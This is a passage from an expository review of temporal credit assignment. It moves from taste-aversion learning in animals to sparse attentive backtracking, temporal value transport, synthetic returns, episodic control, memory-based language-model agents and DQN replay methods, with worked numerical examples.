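It isn't clear that any of this is episodic memory. The aversion forms after one experience, as an episodic memory does, but the recordings show only that the amygdala keeps a representation of a flavour and links it to illness, not that the mouse recalls where or when it drank. The ventral hippocampus was among the regions that responded more to the familiar flavour than to the new one. Fruit flies can also revise a memory after a delayed bad outcome. *Visceral signaling of post-ingestive malaise directs memory updating in Drosophila* (Senapati, 2026) reports that flies trained to link an odour with sugar containing a toxin first approached the odour, then avoided it after the memory had stabilised.

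The hippocampus does seem to matter when the link is less direct. In gustatory preconditioning, animals taste two flavours together, later fall ill after tasting one of them, and then avoid the other as well. Talaron, Holmes and colleagues (2026), in *Chemogenetic disruption of the hippocampus impairs gustatory preconditioning in rats*, found that disrupting the hippocampus weakens this effect. The amygdala may be enough for animals to learn to avoid the flavour that came before the illness, while learning to avoid the other flavour may need the hippocampus.

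### Sending an error to a few remembered moments

Machine learning researchers had tried reminding several years before the mouse recordings. Ke and colleagues built sparse attentive backtracking in 2018 to avoid running backpropagation through every step of a long sequence. Their network is recurrent and also keeps a memory of its own past states. At each step it first computes a provisional state from the new input and the previous state. A small network then scores how relevant each stored state is to the present one. The algorithm keeps only the k highest scores, subtracts the next highest score from each of them, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The new state is

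hₜ = ĥₜ + Σ ãᵢmᵢ

where ĥₜ is the provisional state, mᵢ is a stored state and ãᵢ is its rescaled score. All but k of the scores are zero.

In the backward pass, the error at hₜ goes to the previous state as usual and also directly to each retrieved state, multiplied by that state's score ãᵢ. A smaller term adjusts the scores. Backpropagation through time then continues back from each retrieved state for a few more steps.

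The single-unit network from the first section, which had to report the lamp, shows the effect. Its state had faded to 0.0625 by s5, and the error of −0.9375 shrank to a sixteenth on its way back to s1. If the network retrieves only its state at s1, with k = 1, the score is 1 and the state at s5 becomes 0.0625 + 1 = 1.0625. The error is now only +0.0625, and all of it reaches s1 in one step. The result would be the same in a corridor of ten thousand places, except that even less of the original state would survive to s5. Retrieval therefore improves the estimate and gives the error a shorter path back to s1.

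In one test, the network saw ten digits, then a long run of blanks, and had to reproduce the digits. With 300 blanks, the best version of the algorithm got 99.9% of the digits right. An ordinary recurrent network got 35.9% when trained with full backpropagation through time and about 25% with truncated backpropagation. Among networks trained on 100 blanks, those that used reminding also did better on longer sequences. With 5,000 blanks, they got 41% right, while the ordinary recurrent network got 12%, no better than guessing among eight digits.

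Retrieving only a few states seems important. With 100 blanks and backpropagation limited to five steps, a version that retrieved five states got every digit right, while one that drew on all its stored states got 40.5% right. Without the short backward runs around each retrieved state, the accuracy of a version that retrieved one state dropped from 57.9% to 49.0%.

This method still uses backpropagation in almost every part. Backpropagation computes how the error depends on the weights at each step, trains the network that scores the memories, and runs through the steps just before each retrieved state. It skips only the long stretch between those states and the present. This saves less computation than it seems to, because the network compares its present state with every stored state at every step. The work of the forward pass therefore grows with the square of the sequence length. Retrieved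 states may also have retrieved earlier ones, and in the worst case the error could propagate through these links to every stored moment. Ke and colleagues expect this to be rare if only a few moments matter.

They contrasted their algorithm with the transformer, then a year old, which lets each step draw on all the earlier ones at once. They considered this unlikely in a brain. The transformer was more accurate on scrambled images of handwritten digits (97.9% against 94.2%) and slightly less accurate on small colour photographs (62.2% against 64.5%). Developers of large language models later adopted the transformer, and its dense attention (described in a later section) became much more common than retrieving a few moments.

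### Sending value to a remembered moment

A gradient sent to a past state can improve what a network stores about that moment, but it does not reinforce a good action the agent took then. Temporal Value Transport reinforces such actions by changing the reward the agent learns from. *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value* (2019) tests it on tasks with three parts. In one task, the agent can pick up a key in the first room, which brings no reward. It then spends 30 seconds collecting apples for reward. In the last room, it can open a door to a further reward, but only if it has the key.

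The agent stores a summary of every moment in an external memory and learns to read from that memory when it needs to act or to predict value. Each read has a strength, and it spreads its attention over the stored moments with weights w that add up to 1. If the strength passes a threshold, the algorithm changes the rewards at the moments the agent has read from:

rₜ ← rₜ + α wₜ V̂

Here rₜ is the reward the agent received at the earlier time t, wₜ is the attention on that moment, and V̂ is the value the agent predicts just after reading. The factor α discounts value once per jump instead of once per step. The agent then learns from the altered rewards as usual.

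Suppose the agent stands at the door and predicts a value of 5, α is 0.9, and 80% of its attention falls on the moment it picked up the key. The reward at that moment rises by 0.9 × 0.8 × 5 = 3.6. With ordinary discounting at γ = 0.96, a reward of 5 would shrink to about 0.00000005 over the apple phase, which lasts 450 steps at 15 steps a second. Once the key has its own reward, the agent can learn to walk towards it with ordinary short-range methods, so reminding only has to cover the long gap.

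Discounting less, with γ close to 1, let comparison agents learn when the apples were worth nothing. But the return from picking up the key then includes all the apples the agent collects later, which adds noise. In a related task, the agent had to look for a coloured square in the first part and pick out the matching one at the end. With apples worth five points each, the standard deviation of the apple reward was about 25 points, while a correct match was worth ten in a simpler version of the task. Every comparison agent failed to learn to look for the square, but the agent with Temporal Value Transport learned because its return leaves out most of the apples. In the key task, the return it learned from in the first room varied nearly a hundred times less than the full return.

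The agent at the door doesn't need its memory to choose an action, since walking to the door is always right. It recalls the key because having the key affects how much reward it should expect. The agent learned just as easily when the researchers changed the key's colour, so the link doesn't depend on appearance. Reminders can also form a chain. In a five-part task, the agent needed a key to see a coloured square, and needed the square to choose correctly at the end. It learned to fetch the key, although two long periods of apple-collecting lay between the key and the reward.

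Gradients still train every part of the agent, including the memory reads that determine which moment gets the credit. According to the 2018 preprint, the algorithm changes the rewards after the agent has gathered a stretch of experience and before the backward pass begins. In all the main experiments, that pass ran through the whole episode, so the agent relied on backpropagation through time over the same delay that the transported value skipped. The experiments show that recalled memories can carry credit to an early action, but not that an agent can learn what to recall without a long backward pass.

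The method also learns slowly. The paper contrasts it with people, who can quickly discover causes that lie far back in time.

### Learning in advance what a moment will bring

Temporal Value Transport gives the recalled moment a share of everything the agent expects next. This is a problem when an outcome has many small causes. In *Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment*, Raposo, Ritter and colleagues (2021) give the example of a game in which a player can catch as many as 20 balls but gets all the points at the end, so no single catch explains the score. They also point out that the agent must process the earlier and later moments in the same stretch of experience when it learns, which is hard when the delay is very long.

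Their agent instead learns to divide up each reward among the states that came before it. It fits

rₜ ≈ b(sₜ) + g(sₜ) × [c(s₀) + c(s₁) + … + c(sₜ₋₁)]

where b is the reward that the present state explains on its own, c is what each past state adds to some later reward, and g is a gate between 0 and 1 that opens where the past matters. All three are neural networks. In the key task, one good fit has b = 1 at each apple, with the gate closed. At the door, b = 0, the gate is open, and c is 5 for picking up the key and 0 for everything else.

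The agent then learns from the reward

r̃ₜ = αc(sₜ) + βrₜ

where α and β set the balance between the two terms. Since c depends only on the present state, the agent gets a bonus the moment it picks up the key, without waiting for the door. Raposo and colleagues call this bonus a synthetic return. The agent looks back over its stored states while it learns c. After that, the credit comes at the time of the action, and the agent doesn't need to recall anything when the reward arrives.

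In the ball game, the agent with synthetic returns reached the perfect score of 20 after 60 million steps, while the same agent without them averaged 13 after 200 million. The method also solved *Skiing*, an Atari game that gives all the penalties for missed gates at the end. The agent reached human performance in under 1.5 billion steps, compared with 43.5 billion for the best run of the earlier record holder, Agent57. In *Skiing*, the agent ignored the real reward (β = 0) and learned only from the synthetic one. These figures come from the best runs, and results varied a lot between runs and settings.

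Gradient descent trains b, c and g as well as the agent's choices. Learning c does not need a step-by-step pass back through the delay, because each stored state contributes directly to the sum, but it does need the whole list of states so far in the episode. Raposo and colleagues' method therefore relies less on backpropagation across time than Temporal Value Transport does, but still uses it in the same way within the networks.

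Later work has shortened the backward pass further, to a single step in the network that Elsayed and colleagues published in 2026.

### False reminders and missing memories

The mice that learned to avoid Kool-Aid in Zimmerman's main experiment were mistaken, since the drink was harmless and the injection made them ill. In the experiments with light, the mice had not even received a toxin. People make the same mistake when they can't face a food they ate before catching a stomach virus. Blaming an illness on the last new food is right often enough to be useful, but an animal that avoids a food after one bad experience never gets the evidence that could show the food is harmless.

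Artificial agents have false reminders too. On a task that required memory but not long-term credit assignment, an agent with Temporal Value Transport did slightly worse than the same agent without it, because strong reads sent value back to moments that should not have received any. As safeguards, the algorithm ignores weak reads, slightly penalizes strong ones, and never sends value to the recent past (the last 25 steps when γ = 0.96), which ordinary discounting already covers. None of these safeguards checks whether the recalled event made a difference. If the agent strongly recalled a painting on the wall whenever it reached the door, the algorithm would credit the painting.

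Synthetic returns come closer to such a check, because they give a past state credit only for reward that the present state doesn't already explain. But they cannot separate events that always occur together. Suppose a chime sounds just after the agent picks up the key, and at no other time. The rewards fit equally well if the key gets a credit of 5, the chime gets 5, or the two split it equally. Raposo and colleagues acknowledge that the method has no way to decide between such cases. The confusion does no harm until the agent finds another way to sound the chime. To learn the difference, the agent needs experiences in which one event happens without the other, and replaying the old episodes can't supply them.

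The same method assumes that past events matter at only one later point in an episode, which would be false for a key that opened two doors. It also does not count how many times a rewarded state occurs.

A learner can't recall a cause it never stored. Ke and colleagues' network saves a state only every few steps to limit its memory, so it can miss a brief event between two saved states unless the recurrent network carries some trace of it forward. The agent with Temporal Value Transport stores every step but clears its memory at the start of each episode, so it can't credit actions from earlier episodes. It also has to reach the reward before it can credit anything. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player must find a long sequence of actions before scoring, the algorithm never took effect.

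Mice face a similar limit with familiar foods. When a drink they already knew was followed by illness, they did not learn to avoid it and still preferred it to water. The lateral septum, a region deep in the forebrain, responds most strongly to familiar flavours. When the researchers activated it while mice drank something new, the amygdala responded more weakly and the mice did not learn to avoid the drink. A mouse poisoned by something it has safely eaten for days would also fail to learn to avoid it, because the food would have left little for the illness to reactivate.

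## Choosing by looking up past outcomes

The mouse that falls ill and the agent that reaches the locked door both go back to the cause when the outcome arrives. In episodic control, a learner could instead wait until its next choice and then look up in memory how similar situations turned out.

*Hippocampal Contributions to Control* (Lengyel and Dayan, 2007) introduced the idea that an animal new to a task might use a cruder method than planning or habit and repeat whatever worked last time. Statistics gathered over many events should be a better guide than the memory of one event, but planning and habit both have problems in the first few attempts. Planning requires a long search through possible sequences of actions, and limited working memory introduces errors. After little experience all the options look much alike, so a small error is enough to make the wrong one look best. Habits learned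 by bootstrapping need many repetitions, as in the corridor.

Lengyel and Dayan tested this on simulated tasks shaped like trees, two choices deep, with a random reward at each end point. Whenever a reward was larger than expected, the episodic learner stored the sequence of states and actions that had led to it. When it later met any state in a stored sequence, it followed that sequence, choosing the one with the largest reward if there were several. The episodic learner beat an error-prone planner early on, and its lead lasted longer when the trees had more branches, but extra experience hardly improved its performance. The length of the lead also depends on how error-prone the planner is, which Lengyel and Dayan set by hand and admit is an arbitrary choice.

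Samuel Gershman and Nathaniel Daw developed the idea in *Reinforcement Learning and Episodic Memory in Humans and Animals* (2017). They propose that episodic memory helps people and animals learn from very little data and connect actions to rewards that come much later.

### Writing the whole return into every step

Blundell, Uria and colleagues (2016), in *Model-Free Episodic Control*, reduced the method to a table with one entry for each action in each state. The agent plays an episode to its end, then works back through the steps and updates each one:

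Q(s, a) ← R, if the table has no entry for action a in state s

Q(s, a) ← max[Q(s, a), R], otherwise

R is the return that followed the action on that occasion. To choose, the agent takes the action with the highest entry.

Suppose the corridor has a side passage at s3, which leads to a single place, s6. On its first walk the rat goes straight on and finds the usual reward of 1. On the second it tries the passage and finds nothing. On the third it tries the passage again and gets a reward of 2 on leaving s6. With γ = 0.9, the table changes as follows:

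| Action | After walk 1 | After walk 2 | After walk 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1, go on | 0.656 | 0.656 | 1.458 |
| s2, go on | 0.729 | 0.729 | 1.620 |
| s3, go on | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.810 |
| s3, enter the passage | none | 0 | 1.800 |
| s4, go on | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| s5, go on | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| s6, leave | none | 0 | 2.000 |

After one walk, every entry on the path is right, whereas one-step backups would have left s1 at zero for four walks. The rat assigns credit across the delay in a single write because it adds up the return and stores it with every step, without waiting for the next step's estimate. The second walk earned nothing, but the larger earlier return stays in the table, so a dead end does not erase the value of s1 and s2 as it could in a reverse sweep.

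This method also handles the lamp. If the rat can see the lamp at s1, the lit and unlit versions of s1 have separate entries. Rewarded walks set the lit entry to 0.656, and the unlit entry stays at zero.

Blundell and colleagues suggest that the backward pass through the episode may correspond to the reverse replay that Foster and Wilson recorded, but say they knew of no experiment testing this. The order matters less here than in a value backup, since each entry needs only the rewards that came after it. But the rat still has to keep a record of the episode until the reward arrives.

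When a place is new and has no entries, the agent estimates each action's value by averaging that action's entries at the k most similar places. Suppose the rat enters a repainted corridor and finds a spot that resembles s2, s3 and s4. After the first walk, going on has entries of 0.729, 0.810 and 0.900 at those three places, which average 0.813. If the rat has also once turned back at each of them before going on to the reward, turning back has entries of 0.590, 0.656 and 0.729, which average 0.658, so the rat goes on.

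### One lucky visit

Now suppose the food in the side passage is there on only one visit in ten. On average, entering the passage is worth 0.18 and going on is worth 0.81. A rat that tries the passage ten times has a 65% chance of finding the food at least once. After that, the table's value for the passage is 1.8, and empty visits never lower it. Apart from occasional random moves, the rat will enter the passage every time and collect, on average, less than a quarter of the reward it would get by going on.

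Blundell and colleagues note that their rule estimates the best outcome an action has ever had, which equals its expected outcome only if the world is predictable. They also tried storing the latest return instead of the largest, which did worse in preliminary tests. Storing the latest return would correct this rat's choice after one empty visit, but it could also make the rat undervalue a good passage. If a passage had food on half the visits, it would be worth 0.9 on average, more than going on, yet one empty visit would put the rat off it. Averaging all the returns avoids both errors but gives up learning from a single experience.

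The rule can favor the wrong action by chance, even in a predictable task, because the return at each step includes all later reward. In the task with the key, the apples and the door, an agent that ignored the key but happened to collect unusually many apples could have a higher entry for ignoring the key than for picking it up. Temporal Value Transport leaves out most of this noise.

A return also updates only the steps in the episode that earned it. The rat that found food only after being placed directly at s2 would still have a stored value of zero at s1. *Agentic Episodic Control* (2025) describes a later method, ERLAM, that addresses this by linking related episodes in a graph and passing new values along the links.

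### Early speed, later plateau

The 2016 experiments used five Atari games and three first-person mazes to compare episodic control with deep networks trained by backpropagation. Episodic control initially learned faster than all the networks on every Atari game, but some of them later overtook it on *Q\*bert* and *River Raid*. Atari suits a look-up table because the games are deterministic and start from one of only thirty positions. Depending on the game, 10% to 60% of the situations the agent met were exact repeats.

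The mazes were a harder test because fewer than 0.1% of situations were exact repeats, so the agent had to rely on similar ones. In a maze with apples to collect and lemons to avoid, the episodic agent needed fewer than 3 million frames to reach a level that the network-trained agent reached after more than 40 million steps. In a maze with four ends, three of them holding lemons, the episodic agent's average score rose above zero after 20 to 30 million frames, while the network-trained agent's never did.

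One version of this agent used no backpropagation. It compressed each image into 64 numbers with a fixed random matrix, which roughly preserves the distances between images, and compared situations by those numbers. Another version compressed images with a network trained to reconstruct them. The two did about equally well on Atari, except on *Frostbite*, where the trained network did worse. In the mazes, the trained network did better. So the method can solve some tasks without gradients through time or through a network, but it then compares situations only by their pixels.

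Pritzel, Uria and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Episodic Control*, let the reward shape that idea of similarity. A network turns each image into a list of numbers, the key, and the agent looks up the 50 nearest stored keys for each action. Closer entries count for more, with weight

1/(d² + 0.001)

where d is the distance between the keys. If one entry of 0.9 lies at a squared distance of 0.01 and another of 0.3 at 0.1, the estimate is 0.84. The agent stores the rewards of the next 100 steps, about seven seconds of play, plus the table's own best estimate for the state it has reached by then. It can revise stored values quickly. Backpropagation trains the network slowly, using past steps drawn at random, and also makes small adjustments to the stored keys and values.

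Pritzel and colleagues compared the agents on 57 Atari games. The table gives the median score, on a scale where random play scores 0% and a human player 100%. DQN (deep Q-network) was the standard agent of the time, and prioritised replay is a version of DQN that trains more often on surprising steps.

| Frames of play | DQN | Prioritised replay | Model-free episodic control | Neural episodic control |
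|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | −0.7% | −2.4% | 12.8% | 16.7% |
| 4 million | 2.4% | 2.7% | 26.6% | 36.0% |
| 10 million | 15.7% | 22.4% | 45.4% | 54.6% |
| 20 million | 26.8% | 38.6% | 55.9% | 72.0% |
| 40 million | 52.7% | 89.0% | 61.9% | 83.3% |

By 40 million frames, or 185 hours of play, prioritised replay had overtaken both episodic agents on median score. All five network-trained agents in the comparison were ahead of both on mean score, though a few very high scores can dominate the mean.

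Some of the episodic agents' early lead came from how they handled rewards rather than from memory. The network-trained agents had to clip every reward to between −1 and 1 to keep training stable, so a large reward counted the same as a small one. The episodic agents did not clip rewards, which helped them in games such as *Ms. Pac-Man*, where eating a vulnerable enemy is worth far more than eating a dot. But neural episodic control also learned much faster on *Pong* and *Boxing*, where clipping makes no difference. Its advantage over the earlier episodic agent probably comes largely from the trained keys, although the two also differ in how they calculate returns.

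### Retrieval against replay

An animal with a store of episodes could look them up when it chooses, or replay them to train a slower system. Zeng, Diekmann and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling the function of episodic memory in spatial learning*, compared these two strategies in four simulated mazes of increasing size. Their agents saw the maze through a camera and had to find a hidden goal from a fixed starting point. The retrieval agent used model-free episodic control, and the replay agent was a DQN trained on randomly chosen memories. A third agent trained the same kind of network on each step only once, as it happened, without storing it.

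The retrieval agents learned fastest in every maze and the agents without memory learned slowest, with larger gaps in larger mazes. The ranking changed when the researchers tested the routes the agents had settled on. In the largest maze, agents could reach the goal through a tunnel, which is easy to find because its walls guide them, or by a shorter route across open space. After 500 trials, 26 of 50 retrieval agents (52%) were still taking the longer route, compared with two (4%) of the replay agents. After storing their first success in the table, the retrieval agents mostly repeated it. They visited fewer places than the others, but could reach the goal from a larger share of the places they had visited.

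The two agents differ in more than how they use memory, because the retrieval agent has a table and fixed random features where the replay agent has a trained network. Zeng and colleagues caution that fast learning in an animal would not prove retrieval, since a brain could also learn quickly by replaying one success many times before the next trial. Good final routes would not prove replay either, because they depend heavily on how much the animal explores. An online learner with eligibility traces would also do much better than their agent without memory.

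If the goal moves, the retrieval agent keeps the old location's high entries, because a lower return never replaces a higher one. The rats on Gillespie's eight-arm maze, by contrast, gave up an old goal within a few trials. Any look-up they used must have taken recency or bad outcomes into account.

### Evidence from people and animals

Psychologists have tested look-up in people most directly by changing which episode comes to mind. In 2017 Aaron Bornstein, Daphna Shohamy, Nathaniel Daw and a colleague had people choose repeatedly between options that paid out rewards, and incidentally reminded them of one particular earlier choice. On the next decision, people were more likely to choose the option they had been reminded of if it had paid well that time. A reminder would not change a running average of rewards, so the single remembered outcome must have influenced the decision. In a separate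 experiment, a model that draws on individual past outcomes at the moment of choice also fitted people's decisions better than a standard incremental learning model.

In *Uncertainty alters the balance between incremental learning and episodic memory*, Nicholas, Daw and Shohamy (2022) varied how often the better option changed, because frequent changes make a running average of past outcomes less reliable. Two large groups of young adults relied more on memories of individual events when the running average was more uncertain. This fits Lengyel and Dayan's argument that a single memory's usefulness depends on how well the other systems are working at that moment.

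Both experiments gave the reward right after each decision, so they show that people consult single past outcomes when they choose, but not that a stored episode carries credit back over a long delay. The studies of delayed feedback in patients with hippocampal damage come closer to testing this.

The best-known evidence in animals is that behaviour at first depends on the hippocampus but comes to depend on the striatum with repeated training, as *Forgetting Enhances Episodic Control With Structured Memories* describes. Episodic control predicts this order because look-up is most useful before slower learning has caught up. Lengyel and Dayan caution that the experiments did not fully test whether planning in the prefrontal cortex takes over in between. For scrub jays, which hide food and recover it later, look-up should remain the better method. Blundell and colleagues note that a jay does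 better to remember the exact spot than to search where food usually is. But a jay recovering food it hid has hardly any credit to assign. *Why might animals remember?* concludes that evidence for specific learning algorithms based on episodic memory is harder to obtain than evidence from food caching, because it requires fitting computational models to detailed neural and behavioural data.

### Language-model agents that learn in their memory

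Large language models have revived the approach because their weights usually stay fixed once they are in use. An agent built on one can store written records of past tasks and put relevant ones into the model's input. *Agentic Episodic Control* had a language model describe game states before storing them. Most systems pick records by how similar they are to the new task, whether or not those records ever helped, but three systems from 2026 also learn a value for each stored experience without changing the model's weights.

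Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemRL*, store each experience with the request that prompted it and a number, Q, for how useful it has been. For a new task, the system finds the most similar requests and ranks them by an equal mix of similarity and Q. After the task it updates every memory it used:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

where r is the reward for the task. With α = 0.3, a memory at 0.5 rises to 0.65 after a success and falls from there to 0.455 after a failure. A lucky success therefore fades, unlike the rat's entry of 1.8. The language model also writes a summary of the new attempt, which joins the store.

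The tests of MemRL covered coding, operating-system and database tasks, a simulated household and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions. Over ten rounds, MemRL solved 79.8% of tasks at least once, compared with 76.0% for MemP, the best competing memory system. On tasks it had not seen during learning, it solved 79.4%, compared with 76.6%. Repetition accounts for part of the 79.8%, since the models solved 74.3% of tasks at least once in ten attempts without memory. On Humanity's Last Exam, a version that could use feedback only from the same question did as well as the full system (61.0% against 60.6%), because the questions have little in common.

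MemRL's rule treats a whole task as one step, so it does not carry credit back through time, and it gives the same reward to every memory in the model's input, whether or not the memory helped. Zhang and colleagues list this among its limitations.

Liao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *MemQ*, add the missing delay. A memory can matter because it helped the agent to produce another memory that later proved useful. MemQ therefore records which memories the model had in its input when it created each new one, and passes credit back along these links. For a memory m used in a task with reward R, the error is

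δ = R + γQ(new) − Q(m)

where Q(new) is the value of the memory the task produced, which starts at the average value of the memories used. Memory m moves by αδ, and a memory d links further back moves by α(γλ)ᵈδ. This is the eligibility trace again, except that it fades with each link in the chain and not with each passing second.

Suppose memory A helped produce B, and B helped produce C. C then helps solve a task, earning a reward of R = 1. A, B and C each have a value of 0.5, so the new memory does too. With γ = 0.9, λ = 0.5 and α = 0.1, δ is 1 + 0.45 − 0.5 = 0.95. C gains 0.095, B gains 0.043 and A gains 0.019, however long ago the agent stored them. Under MemRL's rule with the same α, C would gain 0.05, and A and B would gain nothing.

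Liao and colleagues tested MemQ on five benchmarks of coding, tool use, data science and office work, and on three sets of multiple-choice questions. The table gives average success rates on the five benchmarks.

| | No memory | MemP | MemRL | MemQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out tasks | 48.5% | 53.7% | 53.2% | 56.2% |
| Last round of learning | 50.5% | 63.7% | 67.3% | 71.5% |

On held-out multiple-choice questions, it beat the best competitor by less than one percentage point on each set. Liao and colleagues suggest that such questions offer little opportunity to reuse a procedure.

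On the held-out tasks of LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, MemQ scored 8.6 points lower when it no longer passed credit to earlier memories. That gap partly reflects how badly the weakened version did, since it scored 42.9%, less than the same model with no memory (44.8%). Retrieval by similarity alone scored 50.5%, about a point below the full MemQ. The evidence for passing credit back is stronger on BFCL, a test of tool use, where the full system scored 62.4%, the version that didn't pass credit back about 58%, and retrieval by similarity 55.5%. MemQ's links record only that a memory was in the input, so a useless memory retrieved alongside a good one also becomes a parent and receives credit from everything that follows.

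### Changing the choice directly

MemRL and MemQ learn which memories to show the model. JitRL, the system in *Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026), is closer to the original episodic control because it stores returns for individual actions and uses them to directly change which action it chooses. After each episode, a language model reads the whole record and scores how much each action contributed. For each step, the system adds up the discounted scores from that step onwards and stores the total with a short description of the situation and the action.

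At the next choice it retrieves the most similar situations. V is the average of all their returns, and Q(a) is the average of those in which the agent took action a. The difference, Q(a) − V, is the action's advantage. The system then changes the model's score for each candidate action:

new score = old score + β[Q(a) − V]

where β sets how far memory can override the model. An action with no history sometimes gets a bonus, which shrinks as the store fills up. Because the rule averages returns, one lucky outcome has less influence than under the maximum rule.

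One task was to find customer reviews on a shop's administration site. The reviews were under the "Marketing" menu, but the model gave "Catalog" a higher score, 0.90 against 0.70. Memory lowered the score for "Catalog" to 0.40 and raised the score for "Marketing" to 1.40. If these were the only two candidates, the chance of choosing "Marketing" would rise from 45% to 73%.

On WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic websites, the agent tried each task five times. By the last attempt it succeeded on 51.4% of tasks, compared with 36.3% for the same model without learning and 43.0% for the best competitor, which kept past transcripts in the model's input. In the text adventure *Zork 1*, it scored 69 after 50 games, against 54 for the best competing method. When the agent received the same retrieved information in its prompt but its action scores were left unchanged, success on the administration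 site fell from 52.3% to 48.4%, so part of the gain comes from changing those scores directly.

JitRL also beat WebRL, an agent whose weights were trained by reinforcement learning, with a success rate of 60.0% against 46.1% on a smaller set of web tasks. JitRL cost about $290, compared with about $9,900 for training. The two agents used different base models, so the learning method may not explain the whole gap in success. JitRL's store held experience from other tasks as well as earlier attempts at the same one. When it held only experience from other tasks, success rose from 23.4% without learning to 37.0% on the shopping site, but only from 37.3% to 38.7% on GitLab, a site for managing code.

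### What the fixed network contributes

None of these three systems uses a gradient after deployment. Like the rat's table, they avoid structural credit assignment by giving every memory or action its own number. They can do this because backpropagation has already trained a very large network that handles most of what they would otherwise have to learn. The network identifies which situations are alike, turns a long record into a reusable summary, and adapts an old procedure to a new task. In JitRL it also does much of the temporal credit assignment, since the returns depend on the language model's assessment of which steps mattered. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong assessment would produce wrong advantages.

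The episodic agent that projected Atari screens through a random matrix had no such help. It still learned quickly, but it could not discover that two very different screens called for the same move. JitRL has that knowledge from the start, but it can only re-rank actions that the model proposes. If the model had never listed "Marketing" as an option, the agent would never have clicked on it, and the store would have held no return for it.

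## How deep networks learn from stored experience

The language model inside JitRL could identify which steps of a long record had mattered because backpropagation had already trained it. But backpropagation is only part of how most agents learn from delayed reward. Deep reinforcement learning has long used one method to assign credit across time and another, backpropagation, to assign it across a network's weights. The clearest case is the deep Q-network (DQN), the agent that the episodic methods were compared with on Atari.

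### One target at a time

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to play seven games from the screen. Its input is the last four frames, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels. Its output is one number for each joystick action, the estimated value Q(s, a) of taking action a in situation s. The algorithm learns from single transitions, each consisting of a situation, an action, the reward r and the next situation s′. For each one it computes a target

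y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′; θ⁻)

and then moves the weights θ in proportion to

[y − Q(s, a; θ)] ∇Q(s, a; θ)

The max is the highest estimated value of any action a′ in the next situation, θ⁻ is an older copy of the weights, and ∇Q measures how fast the estimate changes with each weight. The term in brackets is the prediction error.

The gradient runs through only one of the two estimates, the value of the current state. Suppose the network values s4 at 0.5 and the older copy values s5 at 0.8. With γ = 0.9, the target for s4 is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and the error is 0.22. Backpropagation works out how to change the weights to raise 0.5 towards 0.72, and treats 0.72 as a fixed number. If the gradient also ran through the value of s5, the algorithm could shrink the error by lowering that value. The state next to the reward would then lose value only because the estimate for the state before it was still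 too low.

So the backward pass does not span the delay between an action and its reward. Mnih and colleagues note that feedback on an action may arrive thousands of steps later, but their backward pass runs only through the network's four layers of weights. Bootstrapping carries value back across the delay, as it did in the corridor.

The older copy keeps the network's targets from shifting with every update, but it also makes value move back to earlier places more slowly. A common setting refreshes the copy every 10,000 steps. Between refreshes, value can move back only one place, because the target for s3 uses the old value of s4. If the network kept the five places entirely separate, s1 would stay at zero until the fourth refresh, at step 40,000. In practice, places that look alike share weights, so some value spreads between them earlier, whether or not it is accurate.

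### Random, surprising and backward replay

DQN stores its latest million frames in a replay buffer and trains on 32 transitions at a time, drawn at random. Mnih and colleagues gave three reasons for this. Each experience can be used in many updates. Learning from successive frames in order is inefficient because they are nearly identical. An agent that learns only from its current behavior can also get trapped, because if it prefers moving left, it sees mostly the left of the screen and trains on little else. None of these reasons is about carrying credit back in time, and random replay does that badly. Suppose a tabular learner with a learning rate of 1 stores only the five transitions of one rewarded walk. To carry the reward back to the start, it must draw the transition from s5, then the one from s4, and so on. Each takes five draws on average, so the learner needs 25 draws on average,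 compared with five for a reverse sweep. If the same walk sat in a buffer of a million transitions, each of the five backups would take about a million draws.

Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015), in *Prioritized Experience Replay*, made the draws unequal. They stored with each transition the size of the prediction error it last produced, and drew transition i with probability

P(i) = pᵢᵅ / Σ pₖᵅ

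where pᵢ is that error plus a small constant. The exponent α, which is not the step size, was 0.6 in one version, so a transition with ten times the error of another came up about four times as often. Their agent beat the one with random replay on 41 of 49 Atari games, and the median score rose from 48% to 106% of a human player's.

The stored errors go out of date, however. When the learner replays s5 in the corridor, the true error at s4 rises from 0 to 0.9, but the stored error stays at 0 until the learner samples s4. *Prioritized Sequence Experience Replay*, a 2019 follow-up, also raised the priority of the steps leading up to a surprise. Its median score over 55 games was 109%, compared with 88% for ordinary prioritised replay.

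Lin's backward lessons also returned. Lee, Choi and Chung (2018), in *Sample-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Episodic Backward Update*, drew whole episodes and computed the targets from the last step to the first. This worked in mazes where neighbouring places looked different. On Atari, neighbouring frames differ by a few pixels, so the network gives them similar values, and each backward step takes the highest of several noisy estimates. The upward errors pile up. The researchers therefore passed back a blend of the new target and the old estimate, weighted by a factor β. With β = 0.5 and old estimates of zero, one sweep of the corridor would set the target for s1 at 0.041 instead of 0.656, so the stability costs a good deal of the speed. The agent still learned much faster than its rivals on 49 games:

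| Method | Frames of play | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, random replay | 10 million | 134.0% | 40.4% |
| Prioritised replay | 10 million | 156.6% | 40.9% |
| Backward, β = 0.5 | 10 million | 253.6% | 51.6% |
| Backward, β adjusted during training | 20 million | 348.0% | 92.5% |
| DQN, random replay | 200 million | 241.1% | 93.5% |

The version with adjustable β trained 11 networks in parallel on the same experience and repeatedly copied the best one, so it needed less play but not less computing.

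### Why random replay survived

Later tests were less favourable to selective replay. *Investigating the Interplay of Prioritized Replay and Generalization* (Panahi, Patterson and colleagues, 2024) used a chain of 50 places with a single reward at the end, a task that ought to suit prioritised replay well. When the learner only had to estimate values, and kept them in a table, prioritised replay carried value back faster. With a network, the simplest version of prioritised replay at first made the estimates worse, probably because repeated training on the rewarded step also raised the values of places that shared its weights. Refreshing the older copy of the network less often fixed this, but slowed the backward movement of value that prioritising was meant to speed up. When the agent also had to choose its actions, no prioritised version consistently beat random replay.

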